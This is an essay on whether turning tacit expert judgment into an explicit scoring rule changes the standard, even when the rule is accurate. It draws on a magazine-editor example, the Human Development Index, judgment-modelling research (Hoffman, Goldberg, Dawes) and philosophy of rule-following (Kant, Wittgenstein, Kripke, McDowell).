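# Whether formalising a judgment changes it, however accurate the result

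## The question, with an example

Tacit judgment is skilled evaluation whose grounds the judge cannot fully state. A magazine editor uses it to accept or reject short stories by feel, and a doctor uses it to sense when a trainee is ready to work alone. Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who named the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Organisations that depend on such people often want others to be able to check and repeat their judgment, so they write a rubric, a points table or a formula. The question is whether writing a judgment down as a formula changes the standard itself, even if the formula returns every verdict the practised judge would return. This is separate from the familiar objection that the formula gets some cases wrong.

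Real editors do say they cannot fully spell out how they work. When the interview blog Six Questions For (2010) asked David LaBounty, editor of the quarterly *The First Line*, what top three things to look for in a story, he replied that a good editor doesn't know until the story arrives. In The Drift's *What the hell is this?*, the magazine's fiction team felt obliged to try to explain their taste, since it determines what they print. They constantly receive impressive stories that don't feel right for them. One of them looks for a voice that is sure of itself but that the reader is not completely sure of. That is a real criterion, but a stranger would struggle to apply it from the wording alone.

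Suppose a magazine has one such editor. An assistant rates each story's prose and originality, each from 0 to 10, and the publisher wants a rule that turns the two ratings into a verdict. Rule A accepts the story if the average of the ratings is at least 6. Rule B accepts it if the square root of their product is at least 6.

| Prose, originality | Rule A | Rule B | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 | 7.5, accept | 7.48, accept | accept |
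| 7, 6 | 6.5, accept | 6.48, accept | accept |
| 5, 5 | 5.0, reject | 5.0, reject | reject |
| 4, 6 | 5.0, reject | 4.90, reject | reject |
| 10, 3 | 6.5, accept | 5.48, reject | no verdict yet |

Both rules match the editor on the first four stories but differ on the fifth, which has beautiful prose and an unoriginal plot. They differ because rule B penalises imbalance. When the two ratings are equal, the rules give the same score; as the ratings move apart, B's score drops below A's (the square of A's score minus the square of B's is always the square of half the gap between the ratings). Under rule A, an extra point for prose always makes up for a lost point for originality, however low the originality rating is. Under rule B, the lower-rated quality counts for more, and a zero for either quality gives the story a score of zero. The rules express different ideas of what makes a story good,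 and the editor's four verdicts fit both.

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. Its makers used to average the three, as rule A does, but in 2010 they switched to the geometric mean, which is rule B's method extended to three numbers. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a gain on one could cancel a loss on another at a fixed rate.

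### Which cases the rule gets right

Rules A and B are scoring functions, which are explicit procedures that take a description of a case, here a pair of ratings, and return a number or a verdict. Formalising a judgment means replacing or supplementing it with such a function or with an exact rule. Only the last step in the example is formal, since the assistant still rates by feel. We must also assume that the editor always gives the same verdict on stories with the same pair of ratings. Otherwise, no function of those ratings could match every verdict.

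The extension of a standard is the set of all cases it applies to, whatever the grounds for applying it. The rule "Accept if the two ratings multiply to at least 36" has the same extension as rule B, even though it doesn't use a square root.

Accuracy is agreement between the function's verdicts and the judge's, so a claim of accuracy has to specify which verdicts it covers. Rules A and B are both perfectly accurate on past cases. Their accuracy on future cases, meaning the stories that will in fact arrive, depends on what writers submit. If every future writer is about as good at prose as at invention, the magazine could use either rule for twenty years and never see a mistake. Accuracy on all possible cases is much stricter, because it also covers stories that nobody will ever write. With whole-number ratings there are 121 possible pairs, and the two rules disagree on ten of them. If the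 editor has a verdict on even one of those ten, at most one of the rules can be accurate on all possible cases. Only this kind of accuracy guarantees that a function and a judge share an extension.

The editor, however, may never have met a story like the fifth one and may have no verdict on it. A tacit standard exists through a practice, the continuing activity of judging, correcting and teaching, and a case the practice has not reached is unsettled. Philosophers trace many unsettled cases to open texture, the feature of a concept that leaves its application to some unforeseen cases undecided. A function can be neither accurate nor inaccurate on an unsettled case, because there is no verdict yet for it to match. "Perfect accuracy" can therefore mean at most agreement on every case for which the judge has a verdict.

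### One function, three uses

Suppose the magazine adopts rule B. A story scores 10 for prose and 3 for originality, so the rule rejects it, but the editor reads it and wants to publish it. What has gone wrong depends on what the magazine was using the rule for.

The magazine might have been using the rule in any of three ways, all with the same arithmetic. If it was using the rule to predict the editor's decisions, perhaps to estimate how many pages the next issue will need, then the prediction failed and whoever maintains the rule should fix it. If it was using the rule to advise the editor, who sees the score before deciding, then the mismatch is a reason to reread the story, and the editor may then accept the score or overrule it. If the publisher had announced that the score decides and that an editor who disagrees with it has made an error, then the magazine returns the story to its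 author and records the editor's enthusiasm as a mistake.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a case with the same structure in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. John Searle retells the story in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) and points out that the two men hold identical lists at the end of the trip. The difference between the lists appears only when there is a mistake. If the detective realises that the man bought pork chops and not bacon, he can rub out "bacon" and write "pork chops". The shopper cannot correct his own error that way. In Anscombe's version, which Frost quotes in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012), he has bought margarine instead of butter, and changing the word on his list to fix this would be absurd.

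Searle calls this difference direction of fit. The detective's list has to fit what happens, while the shopper has to make what happens fit the list. Rating forms in teaching hospitals show the same contrast. A supervisor may tick a box to record how much help a trainee needed in one operation, and a committee may tick a similar box to decide how much supervision the trainee will have from then on.

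Formalising a judgment can capture a standard that already exists, in which case a mismatch between the function and the judge is the function's error. It can also legislate, which means setting the standard and treating a mismatch as the judge's error. A magazine that uses rule B to predict the editor's decisions is trying to capture, but one that counts the editor's dissent as error is legislating. A score used as advice can do either, and can shift from one to the other without anyone deciding that it should. If the editor always defers to the score, the magazine is legislating, even if it still calls the score advice.

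Rule B might match the editor because its designer studied the editor well, or because the editor has learned to do as the rule requires. A perfect record of agreement cannot show which explanation is right, just as two identical lists cannot show which one belongs to the detective. The question therefore remains even if the rule is accurate.

Frost objects to the phrase "direction of fit" because it suggests that the world answers to intentions just as beliefs answer to the world. But the world cannot be at fault for failing to match someone's list; only an agent who could have acted on the list can be. On Frost's reading, Anscombe never held a theory of direction of fit, and her point was about whether the mistake lies in a judgment or in a performance. The objection looks right, but the definitions of capturing and legislating are compatible with it, because they concern only whose error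 a mismatch is. Under a legislated rule, the person in the wrong would be an editor, who can read the rule and follow it.

Making a score final is also not enough to make it a legislated standard. Searle points out that an umpire who calls a runner out does two things at once. The umpire makes a factual claim, which may be false, and also settles the matter, since if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes regardless of the facts. It still makes sense to ask whether the fielder really tagged him. A magazine could treat rule B the same way. The score would be final because the magazine has a print deadline, but everyone would agree that the editor's taste remains the standard and that the rule sometimes gets it wrong. To legislate the rule as the standard, the magazine would also have to claim that the editor was wrong wherever the two disagreed. J. L. Austin,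 whose classification of speech acts Searle was revising, had a phrase that fits this: "a decision that something is to be so".

The argument over the Human Development Index contains something close to that further claim. Two critics, Easterly and Freschi, complained that the multiplicative formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The index's makers replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that the question was whether the new method made sense, and that critics should reject it only if its principles were unsound. On this view, a reader's conviction that some country ranks too low is no evidence against the formula. The makers did offer a principle that people can dispute, that the less one has of something, the more one benefits from an improvement in it, but they had stopped using judgments about particular countries to test the formula.

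### Omission and gaming

Most complaints about scores concern accuracy. One is that scores leave things out, and there is now good evidence of how much. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts, from patents to jokes, and 317 million judgments that people had made about them in the ordinary course of things. They trained some models to predict the judgments using only each text's scores on criteria that can be put into words or code, and a fuller model that also learned from the text itself. In creative writing and academic peer review, the stated criteria missed 34 to 39 per cent of what the fuller model could predict beyond chance.

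The result closest to the editor's case is more hopeful for formulas. Spangher and colleagues found that the stated criteria did as well as the fuller model for expert best-of lists in creative writing, whereas they covered only 57 per cent for stories rated by crowds. But expert selections were often the hardest to predict by any method, so a function could match the fuller model and still get many verdicts wrong.

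The other complaint is that people game scores. This is usually expressed as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying observation about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose the magazine publishes rule A. Writers work out that a 10 for prose makes up for a 2 for originality, and within a season the submissions are full of beautifully written stories with nothing new in them. Rule A accepts these stories, though the editor would reject them. The rule is still right about all four original stories, but it has become inaccurate on future ones because publishing it changed which stories arrive.

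*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the mechanism as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, selecting for a high M does only mild damage. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), M and G are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so the best-scoring candidates tend to be worse ones. The model assumes that goal and discrepancy are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both are rare. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The published rule A is an example of the adversarial mechanism, in which other people who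 know the measure manipulate it for their own ends.

Spangher and colleagues saw a related pattern in machine-written stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the model limited to stated criteria ranked a master-and-apprentice scene first. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The fuller model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth of 22. No human readers were asked which story was better, so the example shows only that the two models' rankings differ. Across tasks, though, the fuller model rated the criteria-bound model's top choices lower than the criteria-bound model rated the fuller model's, as one would expect if selecting by stated criteria loses whatever the criteria leave out.

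If ξ is zero for every possible story, M and G are always equal, and a writer who games the rule successfully has still written something the editor would accept. Anyone who grants that the rule is accurate in all possible cases must therefore give up both complaints, at least while the editor's own standard doesn't change.

### What perfect agreement leaves open

Suppose rule B gives the same verdict as the editor on every story for which the editor has one. Adopting the rule may still shift authority, because the editor used to settle what the magazine's standard was and may now have to defer to the rule and to whoever is allowed to amend it. Unsettled cases may come out differently, because rule B immediately gives a story rated 10 and 3 a score of 5.48, whereas the editor would have had to read it, argue about it and perhaps work out the standard along the way. The grounds for the verdicts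 may change, because a story the editor would reject for being lifeless is rejected under the rule because the product of its ratings is below 36. The people may also change, because writers may start to write for the two ratings and the editor may come to read only for them. This would be an example of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which an outside and usually simplified statement of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning.

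## The view that a faithful score changes nothing

On the simplest view, only accuracy matters. People teach a standard through verdicts and test whether someone has learned it by looking at that person's verdicts. If the magazine's editor retired and the successor accepted exactly the stories the editor would have accepted, nobody would say the magazine had changed its standard, whatever the successor was thinking. By the same reasoning, a scoring function that returned the same verdicts would also leave the standard unchanged.

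The argument for this view is a dilemma for anyone who thinks the function leaves something out. If the missing element would change the verdict on some possible case, the function is inaccurate on that case, and the remedy is a better function. If it would never change a verdict, it plays no part in deciding which cases meet the standard, and it is hard to see why it should count as part of the standard. People may still care about it, as a teacher may care whether a pupil did a sum by hand, but the sum has the same answer either way. Someone who holds this view can accept that a formula may shift authority or alter how people work, and deny only that these are changes in the standard.

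### Matching the verdicts without matching the thinking

Psychologists turned something close to this view into a research method. Many clinicians believed that they read a patient's test results as a pattern, which no simple formula could reproduce. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed giving a clinician the same kinds of numerical information about every patient, recording the clinician's ratings and looking for a formula that predicted them. Hoffman considered a judgment adequately described if a formula predicted it well. He used "mental process" to mean only the relation between the information a clinician received and the judgment the clinician made.

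He was careful about what a successful formula would show. Suppose a clinician rates patients from two scores, X and Y, and the formula X + Y predicts the ratings. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is just (X + Y)². Nobody could tell from the ratings which calculation, if either, the clinician performs. Even perfect prediction, Hoffman wrote, would not mean that anyone had "discovered" the mental process. (His two formulas do come apart if the scores can be negative. When X is −3 and Y is 1, the sum is −2 but the root is 2, so a match on past cases may again fail on possible ones.)

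Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests reveal. A paramorphic representation of a judge is like that formula. It is correct at its own level of description and useful for prediction, but it doesn't show the underlying structure.

A defender of the simple view can accept all this, since the editor's standard applies to stories, not to thoughts about stories. But mineralogists count calcite and aragonite as two minerals because their crystal structures differ, even though their chemical composition is the same. Whether the structure matters depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to know how a clinician would handle an unfamiliar kind of patient has a reason to care about the structure.

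Hoffman's data also gave some reason to trust a judge's verdicts over his own account of how he reached them. One counselling psychologist, whom Hoffman called D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained his method at length. He said, for example, that some scores mattered only in pairs, and only at the extremes. Hoffman built these interactions and nonlinear effects into a model, and its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated with them at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he admitted that he was generalising from a sample of one.

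### Fitting a model to a judge

The usual model of a judge is a weighted sum. A researcher collects a set of cases, each described by K numbers called cues, and asks the judge to rate every case. The researcher then finds the weights b in

Ŷₛ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_K X_K

that bring the formula's ratings, Ŷₛ, as close as possible to the judge's actual ratings, Yₛ. "Close" means that the squared differences between the two, added up over all the cases, come to the smallest possible total. This is ordinary linear regression, except that the judge's ratings take the place where an outcome would normally go. Researchers came to call the weights the judge's "policy" and the work "policy capturing". Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to Hammond's use of the lens model, an idea of his teacher Egon Brunswik.

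The lens model puts the cues in the middle, with the judge on one side and the world on the other. A patient's test scores bear some relation to the clinician's rating and some relation to the patient's real condition. The researcher can therefore fit a second weighted sum, Ŷₑ, to the real outcomes, Yₑ. The lens model equation connects the two sides:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

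- rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judge's ratings (Yₛ) and the outcomes (Yₑ). Validity is agreement with the outcome, whereas accuracy is agreement with the judge.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues (Ŷₑ). It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge (Ŷₛ). Researchers usually call it consistency.
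- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, Ŷₑ and Ŷₛ. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the best formula would.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over, Yₑ − Ŷₑ and Yₛ − Ŷₛ. It is above zero if the judge picks up something about the outcome that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

If the model replaces the judge, its validity is rₘ = G Rₑ. Rₛ drops out because a formula applies its weights the same way every time.

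Suppose the cues predict the outcome with a correlation of 0.6, and the judge follows a policy with a consistency of 0.8. The policy weights the cues correctly (G = 1), and the judge uses no other knowledge (C = 0). The judge's validity is 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the model's is 1 × 0.6 = 0.60. The model predicts outcomes better than the judge does, even though the researcher fitted it to the judge's ratings and used no outcome data.

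A judge with some extra knowledge could match the model. In the example, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second part of the equation is 0.48 × C. The judge needs another 0.12 to do so, which requires a C of 0.25. If C is higher than that, replacing the judge with the model would make the predictions worse.

### Models that outperform the judges behind them

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) looked for this effect in real clinical judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. He then fitted a weighted sum of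 the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings.

The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, since 86 per cent of the models had higher validity than the psychologists they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons.

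Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists into a composite judge, which had a validity of 0.35. A model of the composite did no better, reaching 0.33. This fits the idea that models succeed by removing random error, because averaging had already removed most of it.

A common explanation was that the model separates the judge's policy from the judge's erratic behaviour. Dawes (1979) pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that if the judge's weights hold valuable expertise, they should do better than weights from elsewhere. To test this, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 models with random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. They also tried giving every cue equal weight. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome.

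| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

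The models of the judges outperformed the judges in every task, but random weights did about as well as those models, and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining the information. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had noted did.

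These results favour formulas, but they only weakly support the claim that a formula can have the judge's standard. Weights that express quite different priorities can give similar scores. For instance, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. A formula can therefore predict an outcome well even if its weights don't match the judge's priorities.

Later reviews confirm that the models usually come out ahead. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean validity was 0.55 and that of their models 0.64. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 settings.) These figures probably flatter the models somewhat. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity as G Rₑ and did not test them on fresh cases, and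 they assumed that C was zero in the many experiments that did not report it. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, an earlier analysis, likewise expects a slight improvement under almost any realistic conditions. ("Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing judges with models of themselves.)

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviews only realistic tasks in which the judges got no feedback. The models again did better overall, but results varied a good deal between studies. Models of Illinois graduate students predicting other students' grades outperformed the students by 0.17. Insurance managers predicting which salesmen would succeed outperformed their models by 0.08, and general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant outperformed theirs by 0.05. The models' advantage was larger where the outcome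 was objective than where it was a test score or another person's judgment. This matters for a practice like editing, where other people's judgments may be the only available comparison.

In a recent test of hiring judgments, *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then used their judgment to combine these into an overall rating. The overall ratings correlated with later job performance at between 0.13 and 0.17 in the three samples. Yu and Kuncel then combined the same seven ratings using random positive weights, applying the same weights to every candidate in a sample, and repeated this 10,000 times. The random weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did in 77 per cent of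 the runs in one sample and in every run in the other two.

When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for every candidate, the average validity fell to between 0.09 and 0.16, close to the psychologists' own results in two of the samples. They take this as evidence that the psychologists combined information very inconsistently. But each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, and the pooled ratings would have looked inconsistent even if each psychologist had followed a steady policy. The results show that a single rule predicts better than a mixture of judges, but not how consistent any one psychologist was.

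### Deciding what counts as noise

All these models differ from the judges they replace, and their advantage depends on that difference. If one of Goldberg's models had matched its psychologist's ratings on every profile, it would have had the same validity as the psychologist. But the typical model's correlation with its psychologist's ratings was 0.77, which leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

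This is awkward for the view that a standard is known by its verdicts. If the psychologist's verdicts define the standard, the better model gets the standard wrong for many patients. If the standard is instead the policy behind the verdicts, someone had to decide which part of the practice was policy and which was noise. Goldberg quotes two researchers, James Naylor and E. A. Schenck, who defined a judge's policy as "our best prediction of what he will do", as opposed to what he actually does. Under that definition, every departure from the fitted formula is a lapse by the judge, so a researcher trying to capture a standard ends up creating one.

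In diagnosis this does little harm, because the psychologist and the model can both be checked against the patient's actual condition. A psychologist who wants to identify psychosis has good reason to prefer whichever method does so correctly more often. But Goldberg proposed the method for situations where nobody has reliable information about outcomes, and a magazine editor has no outcome to predict. A model of the editor could only be "better" by coming closer to what the editor really meant.

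Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that judges themselves regard their inconsistency as a mistake. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among its causes. A psychologist who rates a profile 8 on Monday and 4 on Friday, with no new information, will normally admit that at least one of the ratings was wrong. The psychologist's own standard already rules out the inconsistency, so a modeller who removes it imposes no new standard.

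I think the reply succeeds, but it changes the view.

A faithful function now has to return the verdicts the judge would stand by, which may not be all the verdicts the judge gave. Identifying the standard therefore requires asking the judge as well as checking the record of past verdicts. If a psychologist withdraws one of the two ratings, that does not mean the psychologist agrees with the 6 that a model might assign.

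The reply is strongest when a judge has rated the same case twice from the same information. Hoffman tested two people who rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then repeated the task several days later. For one of them, a weighted sum of that information correlated with the ratings at 0.948, higher than the correlation between the two rounds of ratings (0.876). After Hoffman allowed for that unreliability, the formula accounted for all the consistent variation in this person's ratings, so whatever it discarded was noise.

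The other person's ratings were about as repeatable, but the weighted sum fitted them less well, leaving nearly 18 per cent of the variation unexplained even after the same allowance. This person steadily departed from the formula, so a modeller would have been wrong to call the departures inconsistency. The term Rₛ cannot separate the two cases, because it falls below 1 both when a judge is inconsistent and when a judge steadily follows a policy that is not a weighted sum.

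Some of the supposed noise in the best-known data was of this steady kind. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the clinicians' ratings that Paul Meehl had collected, the source of Goldberg's data. Models that included the scatter of scores within a profile fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum did, and the patterns made psychological sense. This shows that the weighted sum left out part of what the clinicians were doing, though not that they were right to attend to scatter.

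The modeller's choice of formula can also move the line between policy and noise. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and their models 72 per cent. 77 per cent of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models to the same verdicts. After that, 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers.

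What looks like noise may also be knowledge that the formula leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 where judges had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 where researchers supplied them, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had not recorded. These averages are all below the 0.25 that the judge in the worked example needed, and the models still did better on average in every group. But the extra knowledge could still be decisive in a few cases. Meehl's example is a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema until he breaks his leg. Yu and Kuncel reply that such cases are rare and that people think they see them too often, so the mistaken exceptions outweigh the good ones. That is a strong reason not to let judges overrule a formula freely when the aim is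 to predict an outcome, but not a reason for an editor to disown an exception that they would still defend after rereading the story.

A judge may follow a pattern consistently without endorsing it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions and concluded that the judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were signal. A faithful model of such a judge would reproduce the mistake. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove a bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. If people applied the bias consistently, the algorithm will codify it or make it worse. A modeller who treats whatever is consistent as policy and the rest as noise would then write a prejudice into the standard, even if the judge would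 reject it on seeing it written down.

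## The view that judging is not applying a rule

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either intelligent. Some philosophers think the same is true of scoring functions. They hold that a verdict is a judgment only if the judge reached it in the right way, for instance by seeing something in a story that was a reason to reject it. On this view, a function could reproduce all of the editor's verdicts without judging any of the stories.

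Many of these philosophers also claim that no function could return all the right verdicts, because no set of rules can match a good judge. A function that did return them all would refute this claim about accuracy, but not the claim that judging is something other than applying a rule.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives an example that tests only the claim about judgment. Someone who has been adding 2 each time reaches 1000. He correctly continues with 1002 and 1004, but he feels cut off from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from his reason, and writing these numbers no longer strikes him as going on in the same way. McDowell thinks that when we expect people who understand a series to continue it, we expect more of them than the right numbers.

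### Why every rule needs applying

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the main argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). For Kant, judgment is the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Any rule for telling this would itself require judgment to apply. Kant concluded that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it from instructions, and that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

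Suppose the editor tells a new assistant to reject lifeless stories. The assistant asks how to recognise one, and the editor replies that a story is lifeless if nobody in it wants anything. The assistant then has to decide whether a character who stares out of a window for six pages wants something. The editor could add a rule about such characters, but eventually the assistant will have to recognise a case without a rule for doing so.

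Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) presents the same regress in logic. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still refuses Z, so Achilles adds (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, it still has to draw the conclusion from them.

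Ryle turned this into an argument about skill, against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since a chess player can know every maxim of good play and think of the wrong one. If considering a rule well required first considering another rule, the regress would never end and the player could never move. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing that certain things are true. Robert Brandom later used the regress to argue that explicit rules depend on norms already implicit in what people do.

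In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected that people often act on what they know without considering it first. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob just turns the knob. If they are right, the regress refutes only the idea that every intelligent act begins with consulting a rule.

The regress also fails to show that a function must get cases wrong, because a function ends the regress too. A pocket calculator working out rule B needs no further rule for how to multiply, because its makers built its circuits to multiply. The editor also rejects stories without consulting a further rule, so the lack of one cannot disqualify the calculator. Any difference between them must lie in what makes the last, unguided step correct or incorrect.

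### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein takes up that question in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he is continuing in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his odd understanding of the instruction as well as it fits ours.

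In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke made the puzzle sharper. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

| Sum | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
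| 12, 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56, 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68, 57 | 125 | 5 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic accepts both your arithmetic and your memory. He grants that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus.

If you answer that you learned a rule, which was to count out two heaps, put them together and count the result, the sceptic can question what you meant by "count". You have only ever counted small heaps, so you may have meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the two heaps had 57 or more things in it. Any further rule for interpreting the first will contain words that the sceptic can question in the same way.

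Another answer is that you were disposed to say 125, whether or not anyone had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this. First, some numbers are too large for any human brain, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith, for example, never carries, so she adds 19 and 19 and gets 28. If her dispositions settle what she means, 28 is the right answer for her. Third, a disposition is a fact about what you would say, whereas meaning plus is supposed to settle what you should say.

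Kripke applied the same reasoning to machines. A calculator is finite, and its wires may melt. Whether a strange result is a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the calculator to compute, which can't be determined by examining the wires. If the magazine's computer starts accepting every story, this is an error because the publisher wanted rule B.

This gives some support to the idea that a function lacks something a judge has. But by Kripke's argument, a person considered alone lacks it too. His solution, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that we may say someone means plus if their answers agree with the community's often enough. Correctness then depends on a practice in which people compare answers and correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this point against language models, arguing that output can fit the pattern of addition without anyone having followed the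 rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate your performance, correct it and ask you to justify it. The editor can defend a rejection, hear an objection and back down, whereas with rule B the magazine's staff have to do all of that.

The puzzle applies to written formulas as much as to tacit standards. Rule A tells people to average two ratings, but the word "average" doesn't rule out a reading on which the method changes for some pair nobody has tried yet. People average the ratings in the same way because they share a practice of arithmetic. McDowell makes this point about proof in general. He thinks it shouldn't worry anyone, because we are right to be confident that the pupil will not write 1004. In his view, it should change only our idea of what that confidence rests on. People who disagree about a concept like lifelessness may end up telling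 each other "You simply aren't seeing it," but mathematics has no such hard cases, so its dependence on a shared practice is easy to miss.

An organisation that replaces the judgment "lifeless" with an average therefore moves from a practice in which competent people disagree to one in which they hardly ever do. This is a change even if every verdict stays the same, and it is often the reason for having a formula.

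### Whether rules can keep up with a good judge

The claim that no function could get every verdict right has a precedent in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that lawmakers have to write in general terms, although on some subjects no general statement is always correct, so they write for the usual case. When an unusual case comes up, an equitable judge corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided if he had known of it. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. He attributes the gap in the law to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker.

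McDowell cites that passage in arguing that nobody can codify a virtuous person's outlook. His example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that somebody has a right to something, even though someone else will be upset. So nobody can be reliably kind without also being able to tell when fairness should decide, and the same goes for every other virtue that might bear on the situation. A code would have to rank all these concerns in advance for every situation. McDowell thinks that however carefully people drew it up, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them, and not necessarily because they had changed their minds.

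*Can Machines Act Ethically* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) explains why people might expect a code to exist. Acting rationally means acting consistently, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep doing the same thing without following something like a rule. McDowell calls this assumption a prejudice. He argues that even when we continue a series by adding 2, what counts as doing the same thing depends on a shared sense of what resembles what. If that sense is enough for arithmetic, it may also be enough for people to be consistently kind without following a code.

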